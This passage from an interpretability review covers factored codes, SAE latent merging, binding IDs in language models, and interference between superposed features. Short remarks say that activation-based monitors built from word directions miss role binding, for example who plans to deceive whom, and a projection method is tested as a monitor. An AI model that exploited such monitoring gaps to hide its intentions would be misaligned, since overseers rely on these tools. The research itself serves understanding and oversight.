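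Other evidence has to come from outside the activations' distribution, and *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses what each variable affects. Suppose one variable controls an object's position and another its colour, and the two change different parts of an image. A rotated variable mixes position and colour, so it changes both parts. Zheng and colleagues search for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between variables and observations. They prove that this recovers the true variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations and effects don't cancel out. Their method is for models that learn to represent a physical scene, and they don't test it on language models.

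In a language model, we could look at the weights that read the subspace. If one attention head reads only a and another reads only b, each head depends on one coordinate under the true axes and on two under rotated ones. We could also test this with interventions, since changing a alone should affect one aspect of the output, while changing a mixture should affect two. Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of work for dense latents, including methods that look for sparse circuits or sparse parameters instead of sparse activations. But if every later component reads both coordinates, there may be no true axes, and it would make more sense to treat the subspace as one multi-dimensional feature.

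### Factored codes in trained networks

The clearest evidence that networks learn compositional codes comes from data with known parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each of the 432 possible tokens combined one output from each process, but nothing in the token itself showed that it had parts.

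To predict the next token, a model must track how likely each hidden state is. Each of the five processes has three hidden states, whose probabilities sum to 1, so two numbers are enough to describe them. Tracking the processes separately therefore requires 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of states requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The main version of the transformers had 120 dimensions and a larger version had 480, so only the larger version had room for the full joint representation.

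After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a model that tracked combinations was predicted to need 135. Shai and colleagues then varied one process at a time to find its subspace. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped very little. The token embeddings were already factored, before the first layer.

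They also tested cases where factoring loses information. If a random token sometimes replaces the real one, the model can't reliably distinguish real tokens from random ones, and its estimates for the five processes become correlated. A separate record for each process can't store those correlations. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information.

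In these networks all five subspaces are always in use, and it takes all five to describe the model's state. But each subspace has a clear meaning, so a joint code needn't be hard to interpret if we can find its parts. Shai and colleagues suggest that subspaces like these may help explain dense SAE latents. The main weakness is that they built the data from separable processes. The noise experiments show some preference for factoring beyond what the data reward, but natural text has no known list of factors to check against.

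Numbers are probably the best example of a joint code in ordinary language models. In the number helix, the parts with periods of 2 and 5 together determine the final digit, though neither does alone. The part with a period of 10 also determines it, so the code is partly redundant.

### Attributes that SAEs merge

Evidence about other attributes comes mostly from SAEs, which can combine attributes that the network represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and activate only one. As in the ten-variable example, the sparsity penalty is lower when the latents are merged, even if colour and shape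 are independent.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, including eight for layer 8 of GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, which means the smaller SAE had missed some information. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of these duplicates resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as we would expect if the larger SAE had merged those latents into one.

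They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Those three parts would fit Max Planck equally well, so the Einstein latent must contain something more specific. The decomposition describes only the dictionary's directions, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses "scientist" and "Germany" separately when it processes Einstein's name. The meta-SAE's sparsity constraint could also produce merged parts.

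*MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes latents that another SAE can decompose, to prevent merging. The resulting latents fired together less often and received better automated interpretability scores, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether SAE latents compose in phrases. If an SAE represented attributes separately, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The researchers placed 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives to each, and checked which latents were still active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents had switched off. But in a simulation with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the latents for both parts.

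Merging would produce this result, since a latent for a yellow shovel would replace one for a plain shovel. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, whose design should make specific latents less likely to replace general ones. They also doubt that interference alone explains the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at earlier layers, so the model may have been representing other information by then. Some losses could also be correct, since a latent for "the word right after an article" should switch off when an adjective separates the noun from the article.

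Other results suggest that many latents are more stable than this. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs but returned in still larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

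Many general features persist when SAE width increases 32-fold, which would not happen if larger SAEs always replaced them with combinations. These stable features could still be merged ones, if every SAE learns the same merger. The test covers embedding models, which compress a whole text into one vector, and features may not persist in the same way in a language model's residual stream.

### Claflin's feature-integration experiments

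*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes, more radically, that combinations of concepts have their own representation. It argues that activations contain both "feature identity", meaning which concepts are present, and "feature integration", meaning how they combine. For example, surprise and a birthday together suggest joy, while surprise and a diagnosis suggest anxiety. An SAE only adds up its latents' contributions, so it would miss anything that depends on their products.

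Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second model has a linear part, Wz, and a nonlinear part based on products of pairs of latents:

q = Σ zᵢzⱼ (uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here uᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers for latent i, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small network then turns q into a correction to the reconstruction.

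Adding both parts reduced the error on held-out text by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. When Claflin trained the SAE and the correction together, the error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an ordinary SAE. The combined model's reconstructions also disturbed the language model's predictions about half as much.

Most of this improvement doesn't require a separate space for integration. In the first experiment, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. An SAE's decoder is already linear, and if both parts receive the same latents, then

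Dz + Wz = (D + W)z

which is just another linear decoder. A better-fitted decoder could have made the same correction. Claflin acknowledges that some of the combinations might be learnable by a much larger SAE.

In the jointly trained model, the linear part alone reduced the disturbance to predictions by 50.9%, and adding the nonlinear part raised this to 51.9%. The nonlinear part alone achieved 8.6%, but almost all of that overlapped with the linear part's reduction. The correction also added almost half as many parameters as the SAE had, so extra capacity could account for some of the gain. The baseline is uncertain too, because the paper elsewhere gives an error of 0.136 for a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents, lower than the joint model's 0.162.

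The behavioural evidence for integration comes from texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. Claflin trained another SAE inside the nonlinear part and chose the one of its 7,500 latents that responded most strongly to differences among these texts. The effect of changing this latent's activation on the scores of formal and emotional words was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). A latent that hadn't responded to the texts showed no such pattern.

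That p-value is only moderately strong evidence, given that the latent was selected from thousands. The layers after layer 16 are also nonlinear, so they can easily produce a non-additive effect on the output. Even if products of latents help predict the SAE's error, the model may have computed "joy" from "surprise" and "birthday" in an earlier layer and stored it as an ordinary direction that the dictionary lacks. A comparison with a plain SAE that has the same number of parameters and a refitted decoder would show how much of the gain depends on the products.

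## Binding features to entities and contexts

A sum of feature directions shows which features are present, but not which of them belong together. Suppose a model has one direction each for red, blue, square and circle, and a single activation vector has to represent a picture of two objects. The vector for "red square, blue circle" is

red + square + blue + circle

and the vector for "blue square, red circle" is

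blue + square + red + circle

These are the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two pictures apart. This is the binding problem, and it arises in any code where attributes combine freely once two objects share a vector. The same problem arises with grammatical roles in sentences. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model, which involve the same concepts and differ only in their roles.

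### Conjunctions, tensor products and tags

One solution is to give every combination its own direction. The first picture is "red-square" plus "blue-circle", and the second is "blue-square" plus "red-circle", so the sums differ. But the network has to learn a direction for each combination, and it has none for a combination that never appeared in training.

Paul Smolensky proposed a more systematic solution in 1990, the tensor product. It multiplies a vector for a role by a vector for whatever fills that role, which gives a matrix. Here the shapes can serve as roles and the colours as fillers. Let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). Multiplying each colour, as a column, by its shape, as a row, gives these matrices, with semicolons between rows:

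red square + blue circle = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

blue square + red circle = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

We find the colour of the square by multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square". The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. The same rule works for any colour and shape, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

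A third solution is to keep the items in separate vectors and add a shared tag to those that belong together. A transformer already has a separate vector for each token, so the four words could have the vectors

red + t₁, square + t₁, blue + t₂, circle + t₂

The model finds the square's colour by selecting the colour vector tagged t₁. This works only while the four vectors stay separate. If we add them, both pictures give the same sum, red + square + blue + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂, and the binding is lost again.

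The table compares how many dimensions each solution needs for 1,000 entities, 1,000 attributes and up to ten pairs at a time. The last column assumes that 100 dimensions can hold 1,000 directions with tolerable overlap.

| Solution | Perpendicular directions | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per pair | 1,000,000 | about 200 |
| Tensor product | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Shared tag | 2,010 | about 210 |

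The figure of 200 reflects exponential growth in the number of directions as dimensions are added, so going from a thousand directions to a million only doubles the dimensions needed. Superposition can therefore give each pair its own direction using few dimensions, but the network still has to learn a million directions. A tensor product avoids that learning but needs far more dimensions. Tags need few dimensions and little learning, as long as the model can search across tokens, as it can with attention.

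### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use tags to track which entities belong together. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts about where people live, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model attaches the same abstract "binding ID" to both members of a pair. In their account, Alice and France share one ID, Bob and Thailand share another, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's ID.

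Two predictions follow from this. If we replace the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text, the model should answer as if Alice lived in that other country, because the new activations have the same ID. If we swap the positions of two countries' activations, the answers should stay the same, because each ID moves with its activations. Feng and Steinhardt tested the second prediction by editing the position information that attention uses. Both predictions held, apart from a small general preference for countries in later positions.

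They then tested whether the ID is simply a vector added to the content:

activation at an attribute = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the attribute a, and b(k) is the tag for the k-th pair, counting from zero. If this is right, subtracting the average activation of first attributes from that of second attributes cancels the content and leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their tags, so that Bob goes with France. Feng and Steinhardt made such swaps for attributes, for entities and for both at once.

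| Edit | Accuracy, first entity | Accuracy, second entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same edits with random vectors | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

In the fourth row, the second swap cancels the first and accuracy returns to normal. This row is the most informative because, if the edits had merely damaged the activations, making both would have done more harm than making one.

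Linear combinations of binding vectors also work as tags, though random vectors don't. The model confuses two tags more easily when they are close together. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and tags extracted from one task worked in others. They also found a question-answering task that the model solves in a different way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

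### Retrieval from long lists

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui had earlier found that the tag encodes order, so "France" is marked as belonging to the first entity. If so, a model could answer a question about Bob by working out that he came second and looking up the second country. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether this still works in a harder case, with 20 groups of entities instead of two pairs, and found that it often doesn't.

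They distinguish three ways to retrieve an answer. A positional mechanism uses the answer's place in the list, such as the second clause. A lexical mechanism uses the word paired with the answer, such as "Ann". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

These normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different ones. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation vector at the last token of the second prompt into a run on the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector encodes "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann's partner",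 the model should answer "ale", and if it points to pie, "pie". If the copied vector has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the right position, so the model seems to represent position only approximately.

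Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms compensates. A token's vector can't contain information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can record Tim as its partner, and the model can use this to answer "What does Tim love?" But the vector at "Tim" can't record tea, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model must get a pointer to Tim from somewhere else and follow it. As expected, the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it came last.

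A copied pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from a copy of the answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that was not in the original list. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer made the model answer "cod", as we would expect if the vector held a pointer to an item missing from the list. Copying it one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so the model can name items that are not in the list.

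Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well the three mechanisms together explain the models' answers. They predicted the probability of each answer from a broad bump around the position plus a sharp spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the predictions for Gemma scored 0.95 on average. A single spike at the position scored 0.44, worse than giving every answer equal probability (0.50). The same mixture of mechanisms appeared on two tasks in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the researchers ran all ten of their tasks on only two of the models.

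Long filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional one. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The three signals probably differ in how easily we could label them. We could write down the meaning of a direction for "my partner is Ann" and use that label in every text about Ann, whereas a signal for "second clause" refers to a different person in each text.

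### A grid of entities and relations

Most texts give more than one fact about each entity, and a tag for the entity alone cannot tell those facts apart. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied short stories with three entities and four relations. In one set, each person has a birthplace, a current city, a city they love and a city they dislike. Each of the 12 cities belongs to a cell in a grid, indexed by the order in which the story introduces the entities and the relations.

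Dai and colleagues fitted a linear projection from the activations at the city names to these two numbers. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five dimensions in the middle layers were enough to predict both numbers well. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along another. Shuffling the attributes of later entities left the grid largely intact, so the numbers reflect more than word order. Relations with similar meanings also lay closer together.

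The model uses the grid to answer questions. Dai and colleagues gave it analogies, such as asking what goes with Jose if Sean goes with Perm, the city where Sean lives now. When they moved Perm's activation one step along the relation direction, the model's answer shifted towards the city linked to Jose by the next relation. Disturbing activations within the grid's subspace greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random subspace hardly changed it.

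If tags lie in order along a line, neighbouring tags are close together. This would explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw errors cluster around the right position, and it fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that nearby tags are harder to distinguish. Arranging tags along a line saves dimensions, but the tags get closer together as the list gets longer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

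The grid's location depends on what the story is about. A projection fitted to stories about cities often failed on stories about jobs or products. Dai and colleagues then shifted the activations by the average difference between the two kinds of story, and the projection worked again. They conclude that the grid keeps its structure but changes location between contexts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Dai and colleagues define the shift as an average over activations from the same cell. Each cell therefore has its own shift, and we have to know the cell that the projection is supposed to predict before we can apply it. They also found that the shift vector alone sometimes predicted the cell better than the unshifted activation did, and they acknowledge that the vector may contain information about the cell. Using a single shift for all 12 cells would be a fairer test.

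They also tried the method as a way to monitor a model. In their example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and the text then states that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The task is to tell from the activation at "female" whether the word belongs to the nurse or the CEO. On 400 texts with Tulu 2 13B, the projection was right 95% of the time when the text followed the stereotype and 94% when it went against it. An earlier method based on binding vectors scored about 93% and 83%, and asking the model directly scored about 100% and 56%. (Dai and colleagues estimated these comparison figures from published bar charts.)

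The gap between 94% and 56% suggests that the model had usually bound the word correctly even when its answer followed the stereotype. But the test was a choice between two people in a fixed template. On real documents, the projection recovered the cells better when the text resembled its training data. Dai and colleagues don't know how the model builds the grid.

Models that process images use order in a similar way. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied pictures of three objects in a row. The information about order came mainly from the part of the model that processes the image, and less from the language part. Probes trained to read an object's place in the row from its own tokens could also read it from the background around the object. Strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected up to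 55% of the models' mistakes on photographs.

### Latents that follow the topic

Sun and colleagues arrived at binding as a possible explanation for previously unexplained dense latents, whereas the studies above started with a known binding task and looked for its mechanism. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some latents stay active over long runs of tokens, and token position doesn't explain why. Many of these latents belong to antipodal pairs, and the active member often switches when the topic changes. For example, one pair switched between text about a casino and text about the search for a buyer.

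A language model described such a latent from five examples. When all five came from one text, its descriptions were specific, such as one about the band Greta Van Fleet and another about childhood trauma. When the examples came from different texts, its descriptions of the same latent were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

To test whether these directions affect the output, Sun and colleagues took web texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair was active. They let the model continue each text normally, then again while steering towards one latent or the other. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether it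 was unclear.

For several pairs, when steering changed the judge's verdict, it usually did so in the intended direction (81.5% of the time in one pair). For the 11 pairs that did best, Sun and colleagues report that between 2% and 5% of verdicts were unclear with phrases from the same text, compared with between 53% and 80% with phrases from other texts. The latents' effect thus seems specific to the current text, as we would expect if the direction were a slot that the model fills with whatever is under discussion.

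But the direction could have a fixed meaning that is too abstract to recognize. For example, one side might mean "the main subject" and the other "practical details". Pushing towards the main subject would then produce facts about the casino in an article about a casino for sale, and facts about healthcare in an article about a clinic. The judge would see a clear match with phrases from the same article and little resemblance to phrases from other articles, even though the direction's meaning had not changed.

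The rise in unclear verdicts doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a continuation of an article about a casino will usually be closer to other phrases from that article than to phrases from an unrelated one, whatever the steering direction means. The correct changes of verdict are better evidence that the direction has an effect, but a fixed abstract property would produce them too. The explanations differ on whether the same topic can fall on different sides in different texts purely because of how the model assigned it, and the experiment didn't test this. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out an abstract feature and that their findings don't prove a binding mechanism, but they lean towards binding because steering brings up such specific ideas.

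The two explanations may also overlap. "Second item introduced" is a fixed abstract property, but in the experiments on lists the model uses it as a tag to look up a particular item. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' latents could still be used for binding even if someone found a general description of them. For example, an attention head might match a token on one side of the direction with earlier tokens on the same side, and so retrieve earlier information about that topic. Finding such a head would be stronger evidence for binding than any description of the latents, and Sun and colleagues suggest that future work look for the circuits involved.

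### Slots, labels and density

Binding shows that a direction can be linear and reusable without having a label that holds in every context. Feng and Steinhardt's tags add to whatever content is present, and they work across tasks. If an SAE had a latent for such a tag, it would be active for Bob and Thailand in one text and for a banana and a box in another. We might accurately label it "second pair", but to learn what the pair is, we would have to find the other tokens with the same tag. An SAE reconstructs each token's vector separately, so its latents can't show this connection.

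Dawlah and colleagues found a related gap in a method that describes activations in words. The method assigns each vocabulary word the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the full activation vector could classify almost perfectly whether an entity was performing an action or undergoing it. A probe on the part of the vector that the word directions capture did worse than one on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor based on these directions would list the right concepts but would not show who was deceiving whom.

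Binding alone doesn't explain density. A slot's direction is dense only if the slot is filled on most tokens, and the tags Feng and Steinhardt found are attached to particular entities and attributes. Suppose one token in ten has a tag and the text uses five tags equally often. Each tag's direction is active on only 2% of tokens if the tags have separate directions, but if they all lie along one line, that line is in use on 10% of tokens, which just reaches the usual threshold for a dense latent.

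Models do not seem to keep all their bindings available at every token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines stories in which the contents of several boxes change. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B showed that the final token's vector did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The model may look up most bindings only when a prediction requires them.

A slot for the current topic is a better candidate for a dense signal, because nearly every token in a passage belongs to some topic. The latents Sun and colleagues studied fit this, since they stay active over long runs of tokens and at least one latent in each tested pair fires on more than 20% of all tokens. But the evidence for binding is weakest in this case.

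## Interference between superposed sparse features

Interference would be consistent with the original view that features are sparse and have fixed directions, whereas curved manifolds, joint codes and binding each replace part of that view. Whether interference can make a sparse feature look dense depends on how much features overlap in their directions and how many other features are active.

### Reading one feature among many

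Suppose every feature direction has length 1. To read feature i, we take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector:

vᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is the interference. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the dot product of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, the sum has 100 such terms. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, reaching 10 × 0.021, or about 0.21.

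Suppose a latent detects a feature that is present on one token in 1,000, and fires whenever its reading exceeds 0.1. On tokens without the feature, interference alone pushes the reading above 0.1 about 32% of the time. The latent therefore looks very dense even though the feature is sparse, and only about one in 300 of its activations occurs on a token with the feature. With a threshold of 0.6, interference alone makes the latent fire on only 0.2% of tokens, and the latent still fires on 97% of the tokens that have the feature.

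The table shows how often such a latent fires by chance.

| Other active features | Standard deviation | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 100 | 0.21 | 32% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 0.42 | 41% | 24% | 7.5% |

These figures assume that features have equal strength and that the directions of the active ones are random and independent. A single feature with strength 10 adds as much variance as 100 features with strength 1. If features that occur together also tend to point in similar directions, their overlaps can add up instead of mostly cancelling. For example, 100 overlaps of the typical size, 0.021, would add up to 2.1 if they were all positive, which is about twice the strength of a feature with strength 1.

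An SAE learns its thresholds, so training might not leave one as low as 0.1. If the SAE already reconstructs the other 100 features, a false activation of strength r adds r² to the squared error, and training should raise the threshold. If the dictionary lacks those features, the same activation moves the reconstruction closer to x and reduces the error by r². Random interference is therefore more likely to keep a latent dense when the dictionary lacks many of the active features.

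### A lower bound on overlap

A model could choose better directions than random ones, but there is a limit to how much this helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the standard bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m,

Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

To see why, we can put the dot products of the d directions in a d × d matrix. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least d²/m, which it reaches when m eigenvalues equal d/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the squared dot products between different directions.

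Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane meet the bound exactly. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, which squares to 0.25, and the sum counts each of the three pairs twice, so the total is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. With 100,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.0206. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0208, so even the best arrangement would have barely less noise than a random one if all features were equally likely to occur together.

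A feature can be present even if a linear readout recovers it poorly. Shi and colleagues show that for d uncorrelated features with equal variance in m dimensions, even the best linear readouts leave a total error of at least d − m times that variance. With 100,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is 98% of the total variance. But in the example above, a latent with a threshold of 0.8 would fire on 83% of the feature's occurrences, and the feature would be present about 93% of the times it fired.

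### When overlap helps

In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* treated interference mainly as a drawback. In its small networks, features formed regular shapes such as pentagons, which kept their overlaps low, and ReLU removed much of the remaining interference. With three directions 120 degrees apart, ReLU removes all the interference from a single active feature. But if all three features are active with equal strength, they add up to the zero vector, the same as when none is active.

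Features in real text are correlated, which can make interference useful. Suppose "Beatles" and "Lennon" always appear in the same texts, and a network has one dimension in which to store both. It can give each word a weight of 0.71. When both are present, the stored value is 1.41, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives the correct reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading is interference from the other word. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas separate dimensions would need a total of 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours the shared dimension.

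In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this on text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines from Wikipedia articles, and trained small autoencoders to compress and rebuild these lists. The setting is artificial, but the features are known and the correlations between them are realistic.

The networks used both mechanisms. "Beatles" was almost undetectable when reconstructed on its own, but with its usual context the network explained more than half of its variance. The other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained it. They also raised the reading for "Beatles" in texts about the band that didn't contain the word, but a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed this false reading.

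Prieto and colleagues found that with 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle in order, as they did in a principal component analysis of the raw word lists. Seasonal words lined up with the months they occur with, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". The circle disappeared in wider networks, which had enough dimensions to make the months nearly perpendicular.

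A ring of months in a plot could therefore come from one circular feature whose value is the month. It could also come from twelve ordinary features, each marking whether a particular month is present, with directions that overlap according to how often the months occur together. A plot of the average activations might look the same in both cases, so the ring alone doesn't refute the view that features are one-dimensional.

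Prieto and colleagues also produced shapes that correlations can't explain. They trained a network to tell where one American city lies relative to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map. When they kept only the map's coordinates and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead reduced accuracy to 22%. They call such coordinates value-coding features and suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrence statistics or appears without them.

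Both explanations may hold for months in language models, so that test can't decide between them. Months occur together in a cyclic pattern, and editing Mistral's circle also changed the month or day in the model's answers. A ring might start as overlap between correlated features, and later layers might then learn to use positions on it. The word-list networks are only a rough guide to language models, because they store which words occur in a passage, while a language model's activation vector belongs to one token.

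### Which overlaps matter

Some features may overlap because they are related, and others only to save space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of overlap structural interference and the second incidental interference. The weekdays might share a subspace because their order matters, while marine biology and abstract algebra might share one because they almost never come up together. SAEs return a list of separate directions in both cases.

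To recover the groups, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix

F = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + v_dv_dᵀ

which stays the same however we order the features. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. F then has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the line. These are the numbers of features per dimension in each group. For any feature, one can then calculate how much of its squared length lies in each eigenspace, and features interfere only if they share one.

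Ivanov and colleagues prove that in toy models, when the features use up all the available capacity, each one lies in a single eigenspace of F. The method is harder to apply to language models because it requires the feature directions, which are unknown. F also can't separate two groups of features with the same eigenvalue, such as two triangles in perpendicular planes. And we can't tell from the geometry alone why features share a subspace, since two unrelated features could point in opposite directions, as heads and tails do.

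How often features are active together provides some of the missing information. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the "effective interference" between two latents as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

where ρ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, π is the share of tokens on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Take two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 that are active together on one token in a million, and two others with a similarity of only 0.05 that are active together on 1% of tokens. With equal strengths, the second pair has 1,000 times as much effective interference. The sign shows whether the two contributions reinforce or partly cancel each other, but doesn't show whether this makes the reconstruction better or worse.

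Unlike the noise calculation, this measure misses the false readings that make a sparse feature look dense if it is applied to the true feature strengths, because any token where one of the two features is absent contributes zero. When applied to SAE latents, it also depends partly on the SAE's design. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found less overlap among latents that were active together in architectures with tightly constrained encoders than in those with freer encoders.

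### Interference and adversarial examples

The clearest causal evidence that interference matters comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. An attacker can create combinations of features that normal inputs never produce, and whose small overlaps all push the network towards the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether this interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using small networks where they could control the amount of superposition. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks easier to attack. When the researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other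 classes did not change that class's inputs.

The attacks also matched the direction that the overlaps predict, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This close match is not very surprising, because the weights of a linear network directly determine the best attack. Transfer to separately trained networks is a better test. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated data, which arranged their features differently. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

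Stevinson and colleagues measured how attacks on image classifiers changed the scores of classes other than the source and target. An attack that changed a classifier's answer from "truck" to "car", for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". In a classifier with ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version is an extreme case that classified only 59% of normal images correctly.

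These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. The experiments mostly concern known class directions at the output, so they don't show how much interference affects the hidden features of a language model.

### SAEs that merge correlated features

An SAE can mix features together even if the model keeps them perfectly separate. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show this with two perpendicular features and an SAE that has only one latent. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%. Feature 2 never occurs alone. The latent learns a mix of both features instead of feature 1 alone.

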